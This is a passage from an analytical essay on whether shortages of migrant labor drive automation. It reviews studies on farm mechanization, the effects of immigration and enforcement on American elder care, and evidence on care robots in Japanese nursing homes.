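Migrants may avoid places where factories are already replacing workers. Lewis used a shift-share instrument to keep such local conditions from driving the result. It predicts migrant arrivals in an area from earlier settlement patterns and national inflows. But Abramitzky and colleagues point out that migrants to the United States have gone to the same places decade after decade since 1980, with a correlation above 0.96, so an estimate for one decade may include the delayed effects of arrivals in the decade before. This is less of a problem for the 1920s quotas because they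 abruptly changed who could come, and the corresponding correlation was 0.64.

Germany provides a natural experiment. In the 1990s and 2000s, the authorities assigned ethnic German immigrants, most of them from the former Soviet Union, to particular regions. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020), in *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation*, found that each additional worker per 1,000 manual and unskilled workers reduced a region's automation inventions by 0.05 patents. The effect was strongest two years after the immigrants arrived and appeared only in industries with many low-skilled workers. A government that uses this result to support migration limits has to assume that reducing the number of workers would increase automation patents. The Bracero patent evidence suggests that it would, but nobody has shown this for German factories.

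Aging can create a labor shortage without any change in migration. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared countries by how fast the number of workers over 55 was growing relative to younger ones. Countries that aged faster installed more industrial robots, and aging alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. They attribute this to a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do most of the manual work in factories. Early aging in both countries may explain why Germany and Japan ended up with so many robots despite opposite migration policies in the 1960s.

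But the robots went mainly to industries where they could already do much of the work, such as car manufacturing. An aging country gets more welding robots because its car makers run short of welders and robots can weld. Its nursing homes are short of workers too, but this research gives no reason to expect as much automation there.

### American farms since 2025

The Bracero debate has returned. In 2025, after President Trump suggested that immigration agents should leave farms alone, his agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said the goal was still "a 100% American workforce" and that "ultimately, the answer on this is automation." The Labor Department then issued a rule lowering the minimum pay of foreign farm workers in the H-2A program, the seasonal visa program that now fills much of the Bracero program's role.

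The department estimated that farmers would save nearly 25% on these workers in the following year. It also expected that annual visas, which had passed 300,000 in 2023, could exceed half a million by 2030, more than the Bracero program brought in during any year. The United Farm Workers, a labor union, sued to stop the rule, arguing that it would undercut American workers' pay. A similar rule from Trump's first term had stalled in court.

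Mark Krikorian, whose 2008 book used the contrast between Japan and West Germany, criticized the rule in the Washington Examiner article *Trump plan to cut farmworker wages hurts America's competitiveness*. He argued that cheaper foreign workers would lead farmers to hire more of them and buy fewer machines. He cited the agricultural economist Philip Martin, who wrote in a 2024 paper for Krikorian's own organization, the Center for Immigration Studies, that when farm wages rise, "farmers substitute machines for workers."

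The arithmetic supports him for crops that a machine can harvest. In an invented example, a harvester that costs $150,000 a year and replaces 9,000 hours of work pays for itself when labor costs $18 an hour, but not after a 25% cut to $13.50. A harvester lasts for years, so a grower has to guess what labor will cost over that time. A government that calls for automation while making labor cheaper gives growers a reason to delay buying machines.

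For crops without a good machine, the Bracero evidence suggests that higher labor costs would instead mostly reduce American production. Krikorian's main example, taken from two online videos, is the radish, which American workers pull by hand and Japanese farmers harvest by machine. Cheap labor may well have kept a working machine out of American radish fields, but that doesn't mean the same is true of strawberries.

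Krikorian accepts that a sudden cutoff could bankrupt some farms. He proposes raising the minimum pay of guest workers by 10% a year for five years, a total increase of 61%, along with public money for research and loan guarantees for machines. The plan addresses what went wrong after 1964, when the end of the program surprised farmers even though Congress had debated it for years. It also implies that scarcity alone may not be enough to make growers automate, since they would need help both to develop the machines and to pay for them.

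### Why some employers automated, and how far elder care is similar

Employers automated quickly only where most of the machine already existed. Tomato harvesters had been for sale for several years when the braceros left, whereas mine owners in the 1920s had nothing suitable to buy. Labor scarcity may encourage inventors, but San's lettuce patents show how long a crop can go without a good machine even when inventors are trying. A nursing home can buy bed sensors, but not a machine that gets a frail person out of bed, washes them and dresses them without an aide.

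The machines also did standard tasks. The harvester suited tomatoes for canning, where a few bruises don't matter, but was too rough for the delicate ones sold fresh. Plant breeders had helped by developing a firm tomato that ripened all at once, so a machine could clear the whole field in one pass. Nobody can standardize bathing this way, because residents differ in how they move, what hurts and what frightens them, and the same resident may differ from one morning to the next.

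Growers sold into national and world markets, so those who could not mechanize were able to switch crops, and shoppers could buy strawberries from another region or country. Economists count this as a successful adjustment. But when a care home adjusts by closing beds, the people who would have used them can rarely get the same care elsewhere.

Limits on migration also did not always make labor scarce. Urban employers in the 1920s found other workers, and if a government closed one care visa, refugees, students or migrants on family visas might fill some of the posts. Care employers are less likely than those urban employers to attract local people, given what they pay. So a limit would probably cause a real shortage in elder care, but the mines had a real shortage too.

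Elder care therefore includes both kinds of work, sometimes within a single shift. Night checks are like harvesting canning tomatoes, since the task is regular and the equipment exists. Hands-on care is more like picking strawberries, or mining before the 1940s. If care homes behaved as American growers did, they would respond to a sudden loss of migrant workers by buying more monitoring equipment and offering less hands-on care.

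## What happens to elder care when migrant workers arrive or leave?

Most research on migrants and elder care looks at arrivals. Economists compare American cities that received many immigrants with cities that received few, to see whether nursing homes in the first group had more staff and healthier residents. A few studies look instead at a crackdown on illegal immigration after 2008, which left many older Americans with less help at home.

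### How to tell what migration caused

Immigrants move to places where jobs are plentiful, and those places may have better nursing homes for unrelated reasons. To deal with this, researchers use the shift-share instrument, which Lewis used to study factories. They estimate how many immigrants a city would have had if newcomers had settled where earlier immigrants from their own country had.

Suppose two cities each had 30,000 immigrant women in 2005 (the figures here are invented). In the first city, 10,000 came from Haiti and 20,000 from Mexico. In the second, 2,000 came from Haiti and 28,000 from Mexico. Over the next ten years, the number of Haitian women grows by 30% nationally and the number of Mexican women by 10%. If each group grew at its national rate in both cities, the first would have 35,000 immigrant women (13,000 + 22,000) and the second 33,400 (2,600 + 30,800). A new factory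 or a housing slump may make the real numbers different, but economists use only the part of the real change that the prediction explains. If nursing homes gained more staff in the city with more Haitians, the national inflow is a more likely cause than local events.

Grabowski, Gruber and McGarry (2026), in *Immigration, the Long-Term Care Workforce, and Elder Outcomes in the US*, applied this method to 13,000 nursing homes in 307 metropolitan areas, with the records of more than 16 million Medicare patients. Their data run to 2018. They counted only women, who do most of the hands-on work, and gave more weight to groups whose members often worked as nursing assistants, the care workers in American nursing homes. For each birthplace, they multiplied three numbers and then added up the results:

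(women from that birthplace in the area in 2005) × (their number nationwide this year / their number nationwide in 2005) × (weight for nursing-home work)

They divided the total by the number of nursing-home residents in the area. An area gained about 0.76 immigrant women for each additional one the formula predicted, so the prediction was good.

### Staffing and residents' health

When the number of immigrant women in an area rose by 10%, nursing assistants worked 0.7% more hours per nursing home resident and registered nurses 1.1% more. Total hands-on care rose by 0.8%, which is less than two extra minutes a day for a resident receiving the average 3.8 hours. In an average area, a 10% rise means about 6,600 more women, and by a rough calculation the extra care equals 20 full-time jobs. Only 1.7% of people born abroad work in nursing homes or home care.

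Grabowski and colleagues estimate that American nursing homes would have needed another 93,000 workers in 2019 to provide 4.1 hours of care per resident per day, a level that an early federally commissioned study recommended. A 50% rise in the number of immigrant women would close about 30% of that gap, so general immigration helps, but no plausible amount of it would fully staff nursing homes.

Full-time staff worked all of the additional nursing assistant hours. Their full-time status may matter as much as the number of hours, because annual turnover among nursing assistants typically exceeds 100%, and earlier studies link high turnover and part-time work to worse care.

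The economists measured residents' health with a single score that combined six problems: pressure sores, urinary tract infections, physical restraints, catheters, feeding tubes and antipsychotic drugs given without a clear medical reason. A short-staffed home can use several of these to save time. A feeding tube saves the time an aide would spend spoon-feeding a resident, and a catheter saves trips to the toilet. The score improved by about 0.01 standard deviations, a small change, for every 10% increase in the number of immigrant women. Among long-stay residents, antipsychotic use without a clear medical reason fell from 9.7% to about 9.2%, and restraint use from 1.75% to about 1.6%. Catheter use rose slightly, but urinary tract infections did not.

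Among patients in a nursing home for a short stay after leaving hospital, hospitalizations within 14 days fell by 0.6%, though that estimate is only borderline significant. The evidence is stronger for the first five days, when hospitalizations fell by about 0.8%. The share who went home and stayed out of hospital rose by 1.1%. The economists found no change in hospitalizations among long-stay residents and no change in deaths in either group.

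The staffing result depends heavily on one modeling choice. Staffing was already changing in areas before immigration rose there, so Grabowski and colleagues allowed each area its own long-term trend and measured departures from it. Without this adjustment, the effect on total care hours is almost exactly zero. The adjustment is reasonable, because without it the instrument also predicts the previous year's immigration, which suggests that it is picking up older developments. Still, the improvements in hospitalizations and successful returns home appear with or without the adjustment, so they deserve more confidence than the staffing result and the improvement in the combined score, which appear only with it.

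Immigration therefore seems to have improved care, but whether it did so by adding staff hours is less certain. The health gains are at the upper end of what earlier research would predict from such a small rise in staffing, and Grabowski and colleagues can't rule out that the newcomers mainly made the workforce better or more stable. The staffing figures are also imperfect, because nursing homes report their own hours for the two weeks before an inspection and the economists had to replace implausible values with estimates.

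A more general criticism of the shift-share method is that it can mislead where local economies have been strong for a long time. If a city attracted Filipino nurses in the past because its hospitals were growing, and those hospitals are still growing, then earlier settlement predicts both new immigrants and better care. Grabowski and colleagues got similar results when they used settlement patterns from 1980 and 1990 instead of 2005. Delayed effects of earlier arrivals, a problem for Lewis's factory study, are less of a concern here because the correlation between the origins of one year's arrivals and the next year's was only 0.37.

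Furtado and Ortega (2026), in *Does Immigration Improve Quality of Care in Nursing Homes?*, addressed the same criticism with a second instrument, based on historical coincidences going back to the 1880s. A town that happened to be booming in a year when many Chinese people came to the United States is likely to have more residents of Chinese descent today, and so to attract more Chinese immigrants, whatever its current economy. The two instruments gave similar results.

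Furtado and Ortega used data from 2000 to 2010. In a 2023 manuscript of the paper, they estimated that a typical five-year increase of 6,700 immigrants in a local area reduced the number of nursing home residents who had falls by 5%, the number in restraints by 34% and the number with pressure ulcers by 16%. UConn Today's *UConn Professor Examines Impacts of Immigration on Nursing Home Care* attributes effects of about the same size to an increase of only 1,000 immigrants, which would make the effect per immigrant almost seven times as large as in the manuscript.

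Grabowski and colleagues left falls out of their main score because a home that helps residents get up and walk may have more falls. They also had records for individual patients, whereas Furtado and Ortega had averages for each home, with figures missing for many small groups. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but the newer one, by Grabowski and colleagues, is a better guide to its size.

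A 2022 version of the Furtado and Ortega paper reported that immigration improved care only in areas where many nursing homes competed for residents. The later manuscript leaves this result out. If the result is right, a home without competitors may use a larger supply of workers to save money rather than to improve care.

### Deaths, and where older people live

In *Is Immigration Good for Health?*, a February 2026 working paper, Grabowski, Gruber and McGarry looked at all older Americans, including those living at home. They estimate that 1,000 new immigrants bring 142 foreign-born health workers, with no sign that they push out US-born workers. If net immigration rose by 25%, about 5,000 fewer older people would die each year, a fall of roughly 0.2%.

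The Japanese blogger himaginary, in *移民は健康に良い?*, retells how the economists arrived at the 5,000. They put immigration in 2023 at 1.3 million, so a 25% increase is 325,000 people. They express this as a ratio to the population aged 65 and over, round it to 0.01, and multiply it by their estimated effect on the death rate and by about 60 million older people:

0.01 × 0.00761 × 60,000,000 ≈ 4,600

But 325,000 is only 0.0054 of 60 million, and that ratio gives about 2,500 deaths. Harvard Gazette's *New study links more immigrants with lower elderly mortality* (2026) reports about 10 fewer deaths for every 1,000 immigrants, which would be 3,250 for 325,000 immigrants. Unless the blog leaves out a step, rounding may have roughly doubled the headline figure.

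Even the lower estimate, 2,500 fewer deaths a year, is large for the number of workers involved. The economists calculate that 325,000 more immigrants would add about 55,000 health workers, which would mean one life saved each year for every 22 workers. Deaths fell mainly where immigrants came from groups that often work in health and care, which supports the economists' explanation. But they found no clear increase in older people's use of health care, and they attribute the drop mainly to fewer people living in nursing homes, where infections spread easily. Medicare doesn't pay for personal care at home, so its records can't show whether people received more of it.

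*Immigrant Labor and the Institutionalization of the U.S.-born Elderly* (Butcher, Moran and Watson, 2021), which also used a shift-share instrument, supports that part of the explanation. Where less-educated immigrants' share of the workforce was 10 percentage points higher, the share of Americans over 80 living in institutions was 3.8 points lower. Butcher and colleagues estimate that an American over 65 in 2000 was about 10% less likely to live in an institution than if immigration had stayed at its 1980 level. Migrants thus help some older people stay out of nursing homes as well as staffing the homes themselves, and a comparison of nursing homes alone will miss the first benefit.

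### When enforcement takes workers away

The effects of losing workers may not simply mirror those of gaining them, because new arrivals take time to find jobs, whereas an aide who stops coming leaves a gap the same day. The closest test of losing workers is Secure Communities, a federal program under which police sent immigration authorities the fingerprints of people they arrested. The government introduced it county by county from 2008 and covered the whole country by early 2013, so economists can compare counties that already had the program with those that did not yet have it.

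About 96% of the people deported under the program were men, while nearly all domestic workers who help older people are women, so the program probably affected care through fear. Women who lacked legal status, or whose husbands did, worked fewer hours or avoided jobs that might bring them into contact with the police.

*Immigration Enforcement and the Institutionalization of Elderly Americans* (Almuhaisen, Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado, 2023) found that the enforcement program Secure Communities raised the share of Americans over 65 living in institutions by 0.26 percentage points, or 6.8%. The increase did not begin before the program arrived. It was larger among white and college-educated people, who are more likely to be able to pay for help at home, and among people with moderate disabilities. These are the people whose choice between home and an institution depends most on finding a housekeeper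 or aide. Housekeepers, personal care aides and home health workers all appear to have worked fewer hours, with most of the decline among less-educated Hispanic workers from Mexico and Central America.

Families also took over some of the care. In *Are low-skilled immigration and coresidence substitutes?*, Toshmatova found that the share of single, US-born people aged 80 and over living with an adult child rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 3.7%, after the program began. Married people, who can often rely on a spouse, showed no clear change. The share of single older people living with an unemployed person of working age also rose, by 0.3 points from a low base.

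These findings are compatible, because institutions and shared homes can both gain residents when fewer older people manage alone. Toshmatova thinks the two studies may differ because of the different age groups they covered and because she studied only people born in the United States. One simple explanation is that older people moved in with a child if they had one who could take them, and otherwise into an institution, but neither study tracked individuals over time.

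Timing is a problem for both studies because Secure Communities spread during and after the 2008 recession, when many adults lost their jobs and moved in with their parents. Comparing counties in the same year accounts for the recession's national effects but not for local differences in its severity. The rise in older people living with someone unemployed could therefore reflect adult children who gave up work to provide care or who needed somewhere to live. Toshmatova calls this result suggestive, and the smaller response among married people makes it less likely that the recession explains the whole increase.

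By Toshmatova's count, 79% of undocumented workers in private households were maids or cleaners, and about 7% were personal care aides or nursing assistants. If losing cleaners and cooks was enough to move older people out of their homes, some of them needed help with housework more than with washing or dressing.

Evidence from Europe concerns nurses rather than aides. Furtado and Ortega cite Friedrich and Hackmann's research on Denmark, where a new parental leave program took many nurses out of work and deaths in nursing homes rose. Grabowski and colleagues cite a study of Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, after which fewer EU nurses worked in public hospitals and more patients had to return unexpectedly. Both shortages came from sudden outside events.

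### The American shock of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has reduced the supply of migrant care workers by suspending nearly all refugee programs and ending Temporary Protected Status for people from 13 countries. This status lets people from countries in crisis live and work legally in the United States for a limited time. *Federal immigration policy may be worsening Wisconsin's caregiver shortage, leaders say* (Code, 2026) reports that some home-care agencies and nursing homes in Wisconsin have given up years-old plans to hire workers from overseas.

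Haitians are among those who have lost protection. Health care unions rallied in Miami in January 2026 to keep it, but by July *The Crisis of Care Work* (Kuttner, 2026) described its end as a further blow to an already understaffed sector. Katie Smith Sloan, who runs LeadingAge, a network of nonprofit providers of services for older people, told Code that home health agencies were turning away new clients and that nursing homes had closed beds and whole wings. American growers likewise cut back after 1964 on crops they couldn't harvest by machine. Sloan was relaying what members told her, however, and didn't say how many staff they had lost.

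In August 2026, USAging published a survey of local agencies that arrange services for older people. Among the agencies, 89% said that staff shortages had reduced care visits for some older people, 81% said that some were going without essential services, and 84% said that people who could have stayed at home with enough support had entered nursing homes (Tanner, 2026, *Elderly Paying the Price for America's Home Care Workers Leaving*).

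These are shares of agencies, not of older people, so an agency that knows of a few canceled visits counts the same as one that has cut hundreds. Tanner also blames low pay, poor benefits and hard conditions rather than immigration policy, and all three existed before 2025. The survey shows widespread shortages and is consistent with the enforcement studies, but it can't show how much of the shortage the new policies caused.

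### Did employers raise pay and hire citizens?

Grabowski and colleagues found that the arrival of migrants had almost no effect on pay in nursing homes. Nursing assistants earned $12.76 an hour on average, and the estimates imply that 10% more immigrant women would lower this by about two cents. The margin of error includes zero and goes no further than about five cents. Supporters of tighter limits expect employers who lose migrants to raise wages until citizens take the jobs, but if that happened in nursing homes, pay should also fall when migrants arrive. The researchers think nursing homes had vacancies they couldn't fill at the wages they could afford, so newcomers filled empty posts instead of competing for occupied ones. In that case, losing migrants would mainly create more empty posts.

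If migrant care workers leave, citizens may not replace them in the way supporters of lower immigration expect. In a 2023 manuscript, Furtado and Ortega found that immigration increased the number of American-born nursing assistants too. They suggest that immigrants took informal jobs in private homes, and that Americans who had done that work moved to nursing homes, where they needed a certificate. If this also works in reverse, some citizens would leave nursing homes to work in private homes again when immigrants leave.

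Pay did rise in private households. Toshmatova found that earnings of low- and middle-skilled household workers increased significantly after Secure Communities began. Families pay for much of this help themselves and can offer more, while nursing homes that rely on public fees often can't. But the higher pay did not bring back enough help to stop older people from moving in with relatives, and it raised costs for the people receiving care.

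Employers' statements from 2026 mostly support the view that few citizens are seeking these jobs. Sloan told Code that few people born in the country are eager to work in services for older people, and that this has long been true. But employers who want more migrant workers have an interest in saying this, and even if few people apply at current pay, higher pay might still attract them. Jason Lee, who heads a trade association of home-care agencies, told Tanner that pay often doesn't reflect the responsibility of the work. Kuttner reports that care jobs start at $20 an hour or less and reach about $25 for experienced staff. One nursing-home worker he describes left to become a checkout clerk for better pay.

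Wage data also suggest that pay matters. Krista Ruffini, who found that higher minimum wages saved lives in nursing homes, told Tanner that home-care workers who move to other industries earn nearly $3 an hour more and are more likely to get full-time work and benefits. Home-care agencies would struggle to match that, because Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, pays nearly 70% of the country's home-care costs and faces estimated federal cuts of $911 billion over a decade.

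Grabowski and colleagues note that minimum staffing laws and subsidies reserved for wages raised nursing-home staffing by 1% to 5%, which is more than they expect from a 10% increase in the number of immigrant women. But after California raised its minimum staffing levels in 2018, more than half of its nursing homes asked for exemptions because they couldn't fill nursing-assistant posts.

The wage data in these studies end well before 2025, so they can't show whether the latest losses have raised pay. Judging by the older evidence, nursing-home pay is unlikely to rise much unless governments fund the increase.

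### Did providers turn to technology?

None of the studies of immigration and elder care described here measures whether providers bought care technology such as sensors, lifting aids or software. Grabowski and colleagues measured staffing, wages and health, and the Secure Communities studies measured where older people lived and how much household workers worked. These studies provide no evidence for or against the claim that fewer migrants lead to more automation in care. Researchers studying the Bracero program could count harvesters and patents by crop. A similar test for nursing homes would need records of equipment purchases in areas that gained or lost migrant workers.

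The nearest thing to such a measure is the use of restraints and unnecessary antipsychotics. Both save labor, as do the drugs that Cawley and colleagues found in nursing homes facing high wages, and both became less common when immigrants arrived. At least until 2018, then, nursing homes with fewer workers relied more on substitutes for labor, but the substitutes that researchers measured were restraints and drugs. Grabowski told Harvard Gazette that technology "can help a little at the margins" but won't replace the workers. This is an experienced researcher's judgment, but his studies did not test it.

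## Which care tasks can machines do, and what changed where they were used?

Much of what economists know about machines in elder care comes from Japan, where local governments began subsidizing care robots for nursing homes in 2015. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26% had at least one robot, compared with 17.6% of homes in 2016.

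Japan's industry ministry counts a device as a robot if it senses, decides what to do and acts. Monitoring systems were the most common type, in 14.9% of homes. Lifting aids were in 7.7%, aids for walking, toileting or bathing in 5.3%, and communication robots in 2.8%.

### Night checks

A monitoring system usually combines a pad under the mattress, or a camera or radar unit in the room, with software that alerts staff. It can warn them that someone is getting up, which gives an aide a chance to prevent a fall, or that someone is already on the floor, which shortens the wait for help. Simple sensors react when weight leaves the mattress, while systems with AI are designed to tell turning over from climbing out of bed.

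Monitoring robots are the most mature care technology, and they do replace some work. In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used them said the devices reduced their visits to residents' rooms, and 42% said they reduced psychological strain. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 nursing home managers by Eggleston and colleagues, 72% agreed that the devices relieve workers' mental stress. The two surveys asked different questions, but workers may well be less impressed with the devices than managers are.

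The number of false alarms matters as much as the number of falls detected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a home with 80 residents has five falls every ten nights, and that its system detects 90% of them but raises one false alarm per resident in the same period. Staff would get 4.5 real alarms and 80 false ones, so about one alarm in 19 would be real. Halving the false alarms would improve this to about one in ten. The system would still miss one fall every 20 nights, and if the home had stopped its rounds, the person who fell might lie there until morning.

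Monitoring can still save labor. In a government pilot in 40 Japanese nursing homes, managers reported that with monitoring robots, one staff member could give help that had previously required several, although the help took just as long.

### Records and schedules

Care workers record what residents eat and drink, how they sleep and whether their skin is sore. Many homes now keep these records on tablets instead of paper. *‘Carebots’ and the care crisis* (Florek, 2023), a report for the European Federation of Public Service Unions, cites a Japanese union's statement that 70% of nursing homes in Japan have introduced such systems. The report argues that ordinary software has done more for care work than robots have, because it shortens record-keeping and workers like it.

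With a language model, an aide can describe a visit aloud, and the software writes the note, fills in the form and summarizes the day for the next shift. "Ambient" versions listen to a conversation and draft the record without dictation. Two randomized trials published in 2025 tested ambient software, but with health practitioners rather than aides. A doctor's visit is mostly talk, whereas an aide who turns a resident in bed and notices a red patch on her hip may say nothing about it. The aide still has to notice and report the patch. She also has to check the finished note, because recording that a resident drank her tea when nobody looked could do more harm than leaving the entry blank.

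The time saved is useful but limited. If an aide spends 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift on records and software halves that, the aide gains 20 minutes. That is enough to look after about 4% more people, while the OECD's optimistic scenario requires about 23% more.

Ordinary commercial scheduling software assigns workers to shifts and plans routes between home visits. It can cut travel time, which leaves workers more time for care. A manager still has to decide who goes without a visit when two aides call in sick.

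### Lifting and moving people

Some lifting aids are frames the aide wears to support the back and hips. Others are machines that take the resident's weight, such as a hoist or a device that helps someone stand up and turn toward a wheelchair. Both kinds are on sale, and more than 85% of managers in the 2020 survey agreed that they reduce workers' physical strain. In the government pilot, the aids helped prevent hip pain among care workers but did not change user satisfaction. Workers said the machines took time to use but also reported better communication and greater safety.

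An aide wearing a support frame still does the whole lift, so the frame may protect the aide's back without saving time. A machine that takes the weight still needs someone to bring it, position the resident and operate it. Lifting devices could therefore help more by keeping workers in the job than by replacing them, though this effect is limited. In the homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied, about 15% of care workers left each year. In a health ministry survey, 14.3% of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason. Together, these figures suggest that about two in every hundred care workers leave each year at least partly because of back pain.

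Florek concludes that robots for physical help have the weakest evidence of any type and the least success in practice. *Robots in social care*, a 2024 Social Europe article by Florek and a union policy assistant, gives as one reason that setting up and supervising the machines can take more work than the routine task they are meant to replace.

### Toileting, washing, eating and medication

Toileting aids include wearable sensors that use ultrasound to estimate how full the bladder is, pads that detect moisture, and machines that collect and wash away waste while a person stays in bed. A bladder sensor can prevent accidents and wasted trips to the toilet, but an aide still has to get the person there, undress them, hold them steady and clean them. Only about four of the 857 homes in the 2017 survey (0.5%) had any toileting robot, and 2.9% had bathing aids.

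Research reviews cited by Eggleston and colleagues describe feeding robots that let some people eat more independently and automated baths that took over part of the washing. Staff tend to welcome machines for heavy or indirect work but object when machines take over bathing, feeding or companionship. Another review found few studies showing that technology consistently reduces support staff's workload.

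Automatic medication dispensers release sorted doses at set times and send an alert if nobody takes them. They are simple and well established, and they suit people at home who can manage their own pills but forget to take them. Someone still has to fill the dispenser, and it cannot detect whether a person swallowed the pill or has become confused since starting the medication. In a nursing home, a nurse also sees every resident during the medication round. Japan's health ministry counts medication-support devices as care robots, but they are not in the three main device groups that Eggleston and colleagues analyzed.

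### Conversation, companionship and humanoid robots

The best-known companion device is Paro, a furry robot seal that Japan's national institute for industrial science developed in the 1990s. It costs about €6,000, and nursing homes in 80% of Danish municipalities have introduced it. Florek reports that studies in Australia, Japan and Denmark found no difference between Paro and a soft toy, or between Paro switched on and switched off. Residents may still benefit from Paro, but if a soft toy comforts them too, the expensive robotics add little. In 2023, British care homes began trying out robot pets that cost about €100.

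Other research is more favorable. Eggleston and colleagues review studies with suggestive evidence that care robots improve mood, increase social contact and reduce loneliness, and in some cases reduce pain and medication use. A Japanese pilot study also found that communication robots linked to monitoring sensors eased the work of night staff.

Automated check-in calls serve people who live alone. Older systems play a recorded message and ask the person to press a key, while those with a language model can hold a conversation, ask about yesterday's sore knee and flag a worrying answer. The technology is ready, but the calls work poorly for people with severe hearing loss or advanced dementia. They also create follow-up work. If an agency calls 200 people a day and 5% don't answer, someone has to check on ten people, most of whom will be fine. A call can replace a visit made only to see that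 the person is all right, but not one in which an aide would have noticed that the fridge was empty.

Humanoid robots have so far mostly talked and entertained. Pepper, which the Japanese company SoftBank sells, can speak, gesture and lead exercises, but it cannot lift anyone. Newer humanoids can walk and handle objects, though their use in hands-on care was still experimental in 2026. A frail person is much harder to handle than a box, because the person may flinch, grab the robot's arm or have skin that tears easily. Humanoids could carry laundry and meal trays long before they can handle people safely. Florek similarly sees more promise for automation in cleaning, deliveries and reception work than in direct care.

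### What changed in homes that bought more robots

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) uses surveys of Japanese nursing homes from early 2020 and 2022 to study what happened as homes adopted robots. The surveys covered which robots the homes had, how much of each task the robots did, how many people the homes employed and how residents fared.

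Homes with more robots also had more staff. In the economists' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, a 10% increase in robots was associated with a 0.3% increase in caregivers. The association was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of them in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. The increase in staff was largest among non-regular workers, who are often part-time and have more flexible contracts and fewer benefits. Fewer employees quit as homes adopted more robots.

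Robots also took over a growing share of the tasks they were built for, and the economists conclude that staff shifted their effort toward work that needs human touch. Homes with more monitoring and lifting robots had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists. This makes the staffing result harder to interpret, because a home with more residents needs more staff anyway. If residents and workers both rise by 3%, the number of workers per resident stays the same.

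Residents appeared to do better in homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots. These homes used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a short commentary from another American think tank, reports reductions of 26% in pressure ulcers and 7% in night-time falls. ITIF doesn't give the starting rates, so it isn't clear how many residents these percentages represent. It also reports 3% fewer full-time care workers, even though total employment rose.

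American nursing homes used more restraints and sedating drugs when they had fewer workers. Like restraints and sedation, a bed sensor saves labor, but it leaves the resident free to get up.

Mobility robots, which help residents walk and do other daily activities, were associated with more falls. The economists suggest that problems can arise when frail people use new technology to become more mobile. Residents may also fall more because they walk more, even if each hour of walking is safer. For example, if a group went from two falls in 100 hours of walking a month to three falls in 200 hours with the robots, falls would rise by half but the risk per hour would drop by a quarter. Homes might also have bought the robots because they were admitting people who were unsteady but could still walk. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much residents walked. Until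 then, a home that buys such a device has reason to plan for more supervision.

Surveying the same homes twice lets researchers see how staffing and care change as a home acquires robots, but something else may have changed at the same time. A new manager might buy sensors, treat staff better and train them to prevent pressure ulcers, all in the same year, and researchers could then mistake the effects of the training for effects of the sensors. The pandemic also disrupted nursing homes between the two surveys. The economists allowed for Covid and for differences in size and management, but they describe their results as associations.

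### What the subsidies reveal

The study by Eggleston and colleagues, which shares three authors with the panel study, uses differences in subsidies to examine whether robots affect staffing. In 2017, subsidies typically covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, and some of Japan's 47 prefectures planned to subsidize far more robots than others. Nursing homes can't choose which prefecture they are in, so if homes in prefectures with larger subsidy plans bought more robots and also had more staff, the robots may be the reason.

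To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose 30% of homes have robots in prefectures with large subsidy plans and 20% do elsewhere, and homes in the first group of prefectures employ 3% more care workers on average. If the subsidies affect staffing only through robots, the whole difference must come from the extra 10% of homes that have robots, so robots must have raised staffing in those homes by about 30% on average.

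In a simple comparison of the 857 homes, those with robots had about 4% more care workers, a difference that could be chance. The subsidy method gave much larger effects of 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall. (Florek, citing an earlier version, swaps the figures for care workers and nurses.) Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison hides the benefit because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots.

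All of the increase was among non-regular employees. The number of regular care workers may have fallen slightly or not changed at all. Eggleston and colleagues say that robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, from an average of about 12. Their estimate is actually larger. It comes from a model of the logarithm of staff numbers, and the coefficient is 1.062, which means

exp(1.062) = 2.89

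or nearly three times as many workers. The same conversion turns the 28% for all care workers into 32%.

Adopting robots is unlikely to have increased hiring that much. Care employers in Japan had about twice as many job offers per applicant as employers in general, so a home would have struggled to find 12 more care workers, let alone 23. The panel study's estimate is smaller, at about one extra caregiver or nurse for every eight monitoring robots.

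The large estimate of 28% also depends on a small difference between prefectures. The average home was in a prefecture that planned to subsidize 0.21 robots per nursing home, and a plan of that size raised the share of homes with robots by about 9 percentage points. Nine percent of 28% is 2.5%, or about one care worker in an average home with 42. Anything else that made homes slightly larger in prefectures with big subsidy plans could produce the same result.

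One possible cause is the way governments drew up the plans. Municipalities asked nursing homes whether they intended to buy robots, and prefectures added up the answers, so an area with many growing homes might have ended up with a larger plan. However, Eggleston and colleagues found no noticeable difference in labor market conditions between prefectures with and without subsidies, and they accounted for local wages, unemployment, population aging and other subsidies. These checks make the method more credible, but they don't measure whether local homes were planning to expand.

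The researchers could not repeat the test for 2018, because subsidies had spread to so many prefectures that too little variation remained. They also had only one year of data for each home. The study compares staffing levels in 2017, although Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* describes it as a comparison of staffing trends.

### Did robots replace workers or help keep them?

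Neither study found that nursing homes with robots employed fewer people, but both measured headcount, and neither reports how many hours of care residents received. A home that replaces one full-time aide with two half-time aides adds one person to its headcount but provides the same amount of care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed, and that care hours per resident could have gone up or down.

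The move toward part-time work may be an effect of the machines. Monitoring systems reduce the work on night shifts, which regular employees often have to cover, so it could be easier to run a home with part-time staff. An earlier version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), found that regular nurses earned less per month in homes with robots, and suggested that they were working fewer night hours. The 2026 version no longer includes wages among its main results. A nurse with young children may welcome fewer nights, but part-time contracts also bring fewer benefits. Flexible contracts may be an advantage for employers, whereas Florek treats them as a disadvantage for workers.

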